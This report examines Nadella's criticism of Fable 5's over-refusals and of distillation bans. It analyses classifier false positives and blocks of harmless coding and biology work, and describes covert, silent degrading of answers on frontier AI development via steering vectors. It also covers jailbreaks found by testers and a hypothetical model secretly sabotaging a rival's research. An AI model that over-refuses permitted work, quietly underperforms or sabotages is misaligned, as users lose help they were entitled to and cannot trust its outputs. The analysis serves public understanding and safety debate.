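# Satya Nadella's criticism of Anthropic's Fable 5 restrictions and its ban on distillation

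## What Nadella said, and about what

In July 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, criticised two practices of the companies that sell access to the most advanced AI models. One criticism was about Fable 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic that refuses some of its users' requests. The other was about bans on distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies forbid their customers to do this. Nadella made the two criticisms on different days and to different audiences, and he singled out a particular company's product only when he talked about Fable.

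### The remarks of July 15

On Wednesday, July 15, Nadella spoke to the engineers who work on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. He complained about using Fable "when it refuses for any random thing", and asked them when they had last "had a creation tool that was so editorially controlled". He added, "It doesn't make sense."

He made these remarks inside the company, and they became public because the business broadcaster CNBC obtained a copy, according to Tolomia's Quartz article *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment and Anthropic did not respond, so neither confirmed or disputed the words. The same quotations appear in Eastmoney's *微软CEO据悉在内部批评Anthropic* (2026), a story from the Chinese newswire Cailian Press, and in NeuronFeed's summary of CNBC's report. This is reassuring about the wording but isn't independent confirmation,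 because all of these accounts rely on CNBC's copy.

None of these three accounts suggests that Nadella also raised Anthropic's policy on distillation at the meeting. In them, he argues that two companies should not own all the world's "token capital", his name for the AI capability that a company builds and owns. NeuronFeed reports that he also praised the decision to put Microsoft's consumer and corporate Copilot products under one executive. Eastmoney mentions the essay he had published the previous Sunday, but as background, and for a different passage. The accounts are short and quote only a few sentences, so he could have mentioned distillation in remarks they left out. However, an attack by Microsoft's chief executive on a named partner's contract terms would have been newsworthy, and a reporter who had the text would probably have included it. It is therefore sensible to treat the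 essay as the only source for the distillation complaint.

It is also unclear what prompted Nadella's criticism. EMARKETER's *Microsoft CEO’s Claude Fable critique exposes the risks of AI model lock-in* says he was responding to the discovery that Fable 5 quietly gives weaker answers when it detects work on sensitive subjects such as advanced AI research. EMARKETER credits the discovery to TechCrunch and the quotation to CNBC, but none of the other accounts links the two. In the remarks CNBC obtained, as the other accounts relay them, Nadella gives no example of a refused request, which limits how precisely anyone can check his criticism.

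### Fable 5 and what happens to a blocked request

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of its most powerful Claude AI model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has safeguards that keep it from answering some requests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), published the same day, explained that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and that Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. So when Fable 5 declines to help with something, it is often because Anthropic has limited who may have that help, and the model may be able to give it.

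Anthropic restricted Fable 5 because it feared that unrestricted access to such a capable model would help people carry out more advanced cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told the magazine that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its guardrails.

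Those guardrails depend on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and block the ones that appear to fall in a restricted category, such as cybersecurity or biology. After a block, Anthropic usually passes the request to a less capable model, which answers it instead. This is called a fallback. In June and July 2026 the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released earlier that year. (Tolomia mistakenly describes it as an earlier version of Fable.) Strictly speaking, a refusal occurs only when the system declines to answer at all.

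Nadella said that Fable "refuses", a word that loosely covers both giving no answer and passing the request to a weaker model. The difference matters for his argument. According to Fortune, Opus 4.8 would answer blocked requests "in most cases", so the typical user who triggers a classifier still gets a reply. That can be annoying for someone who chose Fable 5, which Constellation Research says costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, but it is a milder problem than getting no answer at all.

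Nadella's complaint about "any random thing" concerns false positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake or out of caution. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 after a suspension, it wrote that its new classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Nadella was speaking to software engineers two weeks later. By then, some users had also complained about the rejections on social media.

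### Microsoft's ties to Anthropic

The remarks made news because Microsoft is a part-owner, supplier and customer of Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic pledged to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. This year Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork, a workplace assistant that runs on Anthropic's models. Some of the engineers in Nadella's audience may well have been building on the products he was criticising.

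Microsoft reported more than 20 million paid Copilot seats in April, about 4% of the customer base for its cloud version of Office, according to NeuronFeed. Microsoft also sells developers access to more than 11,000 AI models through its Foundry service, including some from Anthropic and some from its rival OpenAI. In June it announced models of its own, including one for coding, so it also competes with Anthropic.

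Microsoft objected to the terms of Fable 5 well before Nadella complained about the model's refusals in July. One day after Fable 5 came out, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of it because of Anthropic's new data retention requirements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which relayed a report from The Verge. Data retention is a provider's storage of the prompts that customers send and the outputs that they receive. It is separate from training a model on that data, and neither is related to how many requests Fable 5 blocks.

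### The essay of July 12

On Sunday, July 12, three days before he met the engineers, Nadella published an essay called "The Reverse Information Paradox" on X and on his blog. It is mostly about companies' proprietary knowledge rather than distillation. Nadella argues that a company has to give an AI model such knowledge to get good results, through prompts and especially through corrections, and that the model's seller may learn from it. He wants companies to keep that knowledge for themselves.

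In a short passage on distillation, quoted by PPC Land, a trade site for marketers, Nadella grants that innovation needs model providers to have "fair use rights to train models on public data". Fair use in US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's permission. He then calls it "ironic" that the same providers "impose restrictive terms on distillation" and reserve the right to learn from their customers' usage. Later he predicts that businesses will demand the right to train their own models on the outputs they get. He names no AI developer in the passage.

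The link to Anthropic comes from Business Insider. In a story that EconDash reposted as *Microsoft's Satya Nadella takes a veiled swipe at Anthropic*, it wrote that the comments "seemed especially targeted toward Anthropic" and gave two reasons. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained that Chinese companies were stealing its work by using Claude to train their own models. And in June, Anthropic had written to two US senators, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, to say that the Chinese company Alibaba had recently carried out the largest known distillation attack on it.

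The inference that Nadella meant Anthropic in particular is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. It shows only that Anthropic had been complaining loudly about distillation that summer. Nadella's sentence is about contract terms, and Anthropic's are not unusual. The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation* connects the essay to both companies because both ban the practice in their terms of service. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* takes the target to be AI labs in general. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) does too, and also points out that Microsoft has put billions into both OpenAI and Anthropic. The text alone better supports the general reading. Anthropic is a conspicuous example of what Nadella objects to, but there is no good evidence that he meant it more than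 the others.

The claim became firmer in later coverage. Business Insider wrote "seemed", but 杨 (2026), *纳德拉批评大模型公司双标*, a July 13 report on the Chinese site DoNews, described a general belief among outside observers. It cites the same complaint by Amodei and the same letter to the senators. Coverage also made Nadella's tone harsher. Business Insider reported him as saying that it was hypocritical of model makers to complain about distillation. He used the word "ironic" about the terms they impose, and did not mention their complaints about attacks.

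### Sequence of events

- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations.
- **June 10:** Reuters relays the report that Microsoft is limiting its employees' use of Fable 5.
- **June 12:** The US government orders Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) gives the dates of this order and of its end.
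- **June 30:** The Commerce Department lifts the order.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returns, with a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests than before.
- **July 12:** Nadella publishes "The Reverse Information Paradox".
- **July 13:** Reports citing Business Insider connect the essay's passage on distillation to Anthropic.
- **July 15:** Nadella criticises Fable's refusals in front of the Copilot engineers.
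- **July 17:** Quartz and Cailian Press carry accounts of CNBC's report on the meeting.

### Three complaints

Nadella's two statements contain three complaints, and different evidence bears on each.

Nadella's complaint that Fable 5 refuses too much is a claim about how often its classifiers make mistakes. His phrase "any random thing" suggests that they block requests with no sensible connection to danger. Testing this would require knowing how many harmless requests the classifiers stop, and how many harmful ones would get through if Anthropic loosened them. Nadella gave no figures, but Anthropic conceded in its July 1 announcement that false positives were going up, which supports him at least on the direction of change.

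His phrase "editorially controlled" implies a separate objection, which better classifiers would not address. Even if Fable 5 blocked only requests in the categories Anthropic meant to restrict, someone could still argue that the maker of a creative tool should not decide what its users make with it, much as the maker of a word processor does not decide what people write. Someone could also think that this kind of control is legitimate but that Anthropic is currently bad at it.

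The charge of a double standard on distillation comes from the essay and applies to any company that trains on public data while forbidding others to train on its outputs. It would stand even if Anthropic removed every classifier from Fable 5. The restrictions and the distillation ban both touch on AI development. Eastmoney reports that Anthropic's support page lists some questions about building large AI models among those that an older model may answer in Fable's place. But that restriction limits what Fable 5 will help a customer do, while a ban on distillation governs how the customer may use its answers.

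## How Fable 5 decides which requests to block

Whether Fable 5 refuses "any random thing" depends on what its classifiers check and where Anthropic has set the line between allowed and blocked requests.

### From request to fallback

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a program crashes when it receives a very long input. This is an ordinary debugging question, but a hacker might start with exactly the same words, because some crashes of this kind let an attacker take control of the program.

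Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report released with the models, describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). When the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a separate language model trained as a classifier checks it. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. This arrangement saves computing power because the classifier, which needs more of it, runs only on the small part of the traffic that the probe flags.

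The safeguards check both the user's requests and Fable's outputs throughout a conversation, so a block can come late. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Someone doing legitimate work that looks similar could be well into a task before losing access to the stronger model.

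When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, it goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the user gets a notice naming the model that answered. The notice is easier to miss in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

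When developers call Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API), blocked requests do not fall back to another model by default. The API returns a reason for the refusal and a category instead of an answer. Developers can write code that retries the request on another model, or opt in to automatic fallback.

Nadella's word "refuses" is literally correct for a developer who hasn't set up a fallback. He was talking to engineers who build products, and some of them may well have encountered such refusals.

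Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but this seems to explain very little of the problem. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, refused 0.35% and 0.49%. Anthropic counted only prompts that the model declined to engage with, so a prompt that Opus answered in Fable's place presumably didn't count as a refusal. The figures still suggest that Fable 5 itself is no more likely than Opus 4.8 to refuse harmless prompts, and that people who find it restrictive are mostly running into the classifiers.

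### What the classifiers look for

At launch, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the subjects that trigger a fallback. The system card also lists work on building frontier AI models. The classifiers for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry matter most for Nadella's complaint, because many people ask about these subjects for ordinary reasons.

Anthropic says it uses the cybersecurity classifiers because models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and can carry out several stages of an attack by themselves. It worried about "uplift", meaning help that a malicious person could not get from other sources, such as a search engine. The classifiers therefore cover offensive tasks in general as well as writing exploits.

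The test results partly support this. Anthropic asked its models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so sending such a request to Opus 4.8 removes most of the dangerous ability. The gap is much narrower when the task is only to find flaws. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities from a short description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. In a harder test with no hints about where to look, Mythos 5 caused a memory-safety crash or worse in 80.0% of targets, against 61.5% for Opus 4.8. The case for blocking requests to exploit flaws is therefore considerably stronger than the case for blocking requests to find them.

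For biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it had become more concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one example, Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models, which it had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

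Anthropic also ran a small trial on chemical weapons, in which seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better. Ten participants are too few for a precise measurement, but the result is consistent with the other tests. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

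Dangerous and beneficial research are also often hard to tell apart. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they are trying to protect people from. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. People call such research "dual-use".

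These arguments support careful control of research-level biology, but they don't justify blocking a student's question about cells, and Anthropic didn't claim they did. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked because Anthropic had not yet built a classifier that could reliably separate out the risky ones. Anthropic said it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

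### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so Anthropic has to choose which kind of mistake it would rather make. Its explanation of the cybersecurity safeguards describes four kinds of requests: clearly harmless, probably harmless but with a small chance of being harmful, ambiguous (such as a request to find vulnerabilities), and clearly dangerous (such as a request to build a chain of exploits). The classifiers block the ambiguous and dangerous requests. As a safety margin, Anthropic also has them block some of the probably harmless ones, which could easily include a request from the engineer with the crashing program.

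Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so fewer harmful requests get through. A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A user who finds a small gap in the classifiers may only get answers to requests within the margin, and those answers are unlikely to be dangerous. The wide margin also let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

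Evidence suggests that the resulting system is hard to break. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get each model to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could back up after a block. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest against very similar safeguards, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

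However, outside testers found weaknesses in the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions, and with about two more days it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. Another tester, ALICE, could not complete any of its assigned tasks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. This finding comes closest to supporting the word "random", because similar requests near the boundary could apparently get different treatment.

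### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A string of silly blocks is weaker evidence of a bad classifier than it seems. The following example shows why with some arithmetic, using only invented numbers.

If users send 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A strict classifier setting might catch 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones. A looser setting might catch 90% and wrongly block 0.1%.

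| Invented example | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 900 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Harmful share of all blocks | about 1% | about 8% |

The classifier correctly identifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. But harmless requests are so much more common that, with the strict setting, about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. Even the looser setting blocks about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one. An honest user sees only the mistaken blocks, because the correct ones happen to other people.

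Even a very good classifier can block harmless requests, so users can't judge its quality from having been blocked. They would need its overall error rates, which Nadella's engineers could not have learned from using the product.

In this example, moving from the looser setting to the strict one stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 89,991 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. That is clearly not worthwhile if the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer, but it is easy to defend if one of those 90 requests could contribute materially to a biological attack and most of the 89,991 harmless requests get a decent answer from Opus instead.

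The case for the strict setting is stronger when attackers keep trying. If the looser setting blocked 90% of attempts and the strict one 99%, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time against the looser setting and about 10% of the time against the strict one. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so these figures only illustrate why the difference between 90% and 99% may matter more than it seems to.

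Tests of Fable 5 show that some harmless requests are much more likely than others to trip the classifier. The example simplifies this by treating them all as equally likely. If Fable 5 worked that way, a poem would be as likely to be blocked as a question about viruses, and Nadella's word "random" would be fair.

### How often fallback happens, and what it costs

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is the most widely quoted figure about Fable 5's restrictions. It includes both correct and mistaken triggers, but is easy to misread as the false positive rate.

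A false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks. Anthropic's figure is the share of sessions with at least one block, whether or not the block was a mistake. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates can differ greatly. If every session had 50 requests and each request had a 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 4.9% of sessions would include a block, almost fifty times the rate per request.

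In other ways, the 5% figure can make the problem look smaller than it is. A person who starts 20 sessions a week, each with a 5% chance of a block, would be blocked at least once in about 64% of weeks. The figure is also an average across all users. Novelists and accountants might never trigger a classifier, while a biologist might trigger one almost every time and then stop using Fable 5, which would lower the average.

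Independent benchmark results show that the restrictions had uneven effects. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran Fable 5 with Anthropic's optional fallback switched on and published two sets of scores. One set accepted the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in Fable's place, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without it, which dropped it from second place to 94th.

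The difference between those scores comes from questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of an academic science test. Blocks were rare in most other work. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Fable 5 did, however, refuse nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions.

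On these GPQA questions, Opus 4.8 did well enough that a user with fallback enabled would have lost very little accuracy, but a developer using the API's default settings would have received no answer to more than a third of the questions.

Agents' Last Exam, which tests whether AI agents can complete long tasks with checkable outcomes, ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code and found that it refused about 35% of the tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through because the system had flagged a science question as "cybersecurity or biology". Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 by itself passed 15.8%.

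The diverted tasks were different from the others and may have been harder, so one can't conclude that fallback lowered Fable 5's pass rate on them by about five percentage points. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. That 22.0% is higher than the average of the two Fable scores weighted by a 35% refusal rate, so the published figures probably don't all cover the same set of tasks.

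Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 allow a cleaner comparison, because they include the same model with and without the safeguards. The benchmark has 89 practical coding tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a terminal. Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards, scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. A safeguard triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. These blocks reduced Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 by around 70%. The safeguards had much less effect on ordinary bug fixing. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

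How much the classifiers affected programmers depended heavily on the kind of programming they did. The classifiers barely affected changes to an ordinary codebase, but they often interfered with terminal work that resembled security work. They also covered reconstructing a program from its compiled form, which software engineers sometimes have good reasons to do. The blocks followed subject matter closely, so they are better described as overbroad than random, though a developer who didn't know where the boundaries lay could easily have found them arbitrary.

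One commentary on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, defended Anthropic's choice. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the practical alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time, because Anthropic would never have released the unrestricted model to everyone. The writer had triggered the classifiers only when asking Fable about its own system card. This argument is a good answer to the claim that the safeguards made Fable 5 worse than no Fable 5 at all, but it is a weaker defence of the particular settings. Anthropic could have released the model somewhat later with more precise classifiers, and users who pay twice the price of Opus can reasonably object to getting Opus.

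### The June suspension and the July classifier

All of these tests measured the launch version of Fable 5, and Anthropic had tightened its cybersecurity safeguards by the time Nadella complained. The change stemmed from the government's June 12 order, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the order would also have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

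The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, though Anthropic said the workaround gave access only to routine defensive work. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and agencies. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and to Microsoft Foundry and the other cloud services a little later.

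Anthropic had worked closely with the government while training the new classifier, which it warned would flag more routine coding. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If Anthropic was right that the technique posed little danger, the additional requests the classifier blocked were mostly harmless. Anthropic's caution alone therefore doesn't explain the July restrictions, since the company was trying to get its model back on the market after a government order.

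Within days of Fable 5's return, some users reported that it was blocking basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic replied on X that some routine coding tasks would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to improve the classifier over the following weeks.

Programmers had more reason to complain about Fable 5 when Nadella spoke in mid-July than at any earlier time, because the new classifier flagged harmless code more often. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

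### Changes from August to November

Anthropic made the first large correction on August 7, with an update that it said had reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school or university biology, and could help healthcare workers with more clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

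To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions.

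If the new classifier still catches nearly everything Anthropic wants to restrict, the 85% figure means that most of the biology requests the old one blocked were ones Anthropic was content for Fable 5 to answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, wrote that the blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. After the update, one person joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

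The update also shows a limit of the invented example above, where the only way to block fewer harmless requests was to miss more harmful ones. Anthropic faces that choice with any given classifier, but a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, or reduce one without making the other much worse. Anthropic took about two months after launch to produce a better one for biology. This supports its claim that the broad block was temporary, but also vindicates the users who thought the block was much too broad.

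For software engineers, the improvement in biology mattered less than the changes that came on September 1 with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the adjusted safeguards as part of a release that also addressed customers' concerns about cost and privacy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. This was a sensible place to loosen the restrictions, because the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws had been narrow.

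Anthropic also said that Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin because it was better at hacking, but produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests that Anthropic intends to block as part of the safety margin. The claim therefore doesn't establish whether users had fewer harmless requests blocked overall. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It kept the biology safeguards the same as Fable 5's.

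Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 and kept the basic arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allowed Anthropic to offer Fable to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded verification programmes. This gives security firms and drug companies a way around the blocks, but it is less suited to ordinary software engineers whose debugging looks like security work. They have to rely on Anthropic making the classifiers more precise.

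## The limits on using Fable 5 to build AI models

Fable 5 also restricts help with building large AI models. These limits affected far fewer people than the cybersecurity and biology classifiers did, but they drew a fierce reaction within hours of launch because Anthropic had hidden them from users.

### What Anthropic disclosed on June 9

Anthropic announced the limits in one passage of a 319-page system card. The company wrote that it had taken steps to "limit Claude's effectiveness" when someone asked for help developing frontier language models, the most advanced models of the kind used in chatbots. Its three examples were pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares huge amounts of text and feeds it to a new model in the first and largest stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which splits that job across thousands of chips and keeps them working together; and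 accelerator design, which means designing the chips.

Fable 5 would give worse answers to a user who asked about pretraining pipelines, without notifying them. A user who asked about a restricted topic in biology would instead get a notice and a fallback to Opus 4.8. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced the passage on his blog the next day, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

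The passage named three methods for weakening the answers:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that reaches the model. For example, the system could add an instruction, invisible to the user, to stick to textbook explanations.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal activations while it works. To find one, researchers can record the activations when a model does something well and when it does it badly, and take the difference between the two averages. If *h* stands for the activations at some point in the model and *v* for that difference, the system replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets how hard to push and in which direction.
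- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small add-on and leaves the model's billions of existing parameters alone. A company can attach the add-on for some requests and leave it off for others, so the same model could serve most people normally and do worse at designing training systems when a classifier flags a request.

Anthropic offered these as examples and didn't say which of them it used. In the revised system card, it confirmed that the original version modified Claude's capabilities at runtime. It also disclosed that early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and that Mythos 5 had shown signs of apparent distress. The launched version did not increase those signs. Still, the episode suggests that it is hard to weaken one skill without disturbing anything else, and Anthropic had to do this for Fable 5 to "still respond helpfully", as Anthropic promised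 in the original passage.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The traffic figure is an average over everyone who uses Fable 5, so the share could be much higher for the organisations affected. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times as much traffic, the share would be about 3%. A lab that trains large models could therefore have noticed a serious decline even if almost no other users did.

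### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. It cited its February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the catastrophic risks from its own models. The specific concern was that Claude would help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

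Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But a contract mostly restrains people who intend to honour it, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic later clarified that it mainly meant foreign adversaries, and points out that terms of service and account bans are almost useless against them.

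The system card also gives a less obvious reason for the model-building limits. Anthropic considered whether a Claude model working inside another AI company might secretly undermine that company's research. It thought this unlikely, but counted the limits as a further protection because they give rival developers less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. The commentary pointed out that this reason fitted badly with the hidden limits, because Anthropic had itself arranged for Fable 5 to covertly give rivals worse help.

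These worries are also in some tension with Anthropic's assessment of the model's abilities. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research, and had not seen the model double the pace of the company's progress. The limits could still matter, since a model that can't replace an engineer may save one a lot of time. But the argument for them then rests on a modest speed-up for rivals, and Anthropic did not estimate its size.

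### A hidden limit looks like a mistake

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a blog post by Jonathon Ready (2026), drew early attention to the passage. Ready's main complaint was that if Claude gave him poor advice about an AI component, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect. Language models often give bad advice for ordinary reasons, so a bad answer is weak evidence of a hidden policy. Ready concluded that developers could not fully trust such a tool.

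Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic (not of developers, as Ready took it to be) is only a partial reply. It does mean that a typical developer should have blamed a bad answer on an ordinary error. However, nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate or rule out the hidden limit in a particular case. The commentary argued that suspicion would do more damage than the limits themselves, because people at a large share of organisations might start to doubt every odd answer on machine learning. It also argued that visible fallbacks would be less disruptive even if they happened ten times as often. This seems right, because someone who knows that Opus wrote the answer can try another tool rather than risk spending days debugging bad advice.

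People who evaluate models had a similar problem. A benchmark score is supposed to describe a particular system, but a hidden limit would lower the score on some tasks without leaving any trace in the results. Tests of AI research ability would be affected most, because they are full of the requests that Anthropic wanted to limit. On a forum for programmers, frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduced several users' replies to the policy change. One wrote that nobody could tell whether evaluations were comparable while the limits were silent, but that testers could now filter the results by which model had served each prompt. Another said that silent changes had made it impossible to benchmark his own workflows.

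### Where frontier development begins

Ready also objected that Anthropic gave examples of frontier development but no clear boundary. For his small travel app, he trained an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can find similar items, and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. He was also fine-tuning CLIP, a model that connects images with text, which he said had been a frontier research project five years earlier. Ordinary software companies now do many things that only AI labs used to do, and he expected the boundary to get harder to draw every year.

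Behnam Neyshabur co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist before leaving the company. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes him imagining Fable 5 telling people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease that it was becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI part of their work.

Anthropic says its classifiers "narrowly target frontier LLM development" and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Neither critic gave an example of Fable 5 weakening its help with a small model, though they could hardly have identified one because the limits are hidden. A reranker for a travel app is also very different from a system for training a frontier model. Projects between these two are harder to classify. A company that adapts a medium-sized model on a few dozen chips may need much of the same distributed training software as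 a frontier lab, and Anthropic has not published a threshold, such as a number of chips or an amount of computing power, that the company could use to check whether the limits apply to its work.

### Safety or self-interest

Other critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use talk of AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy "anti-science". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he described the passage as the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story.

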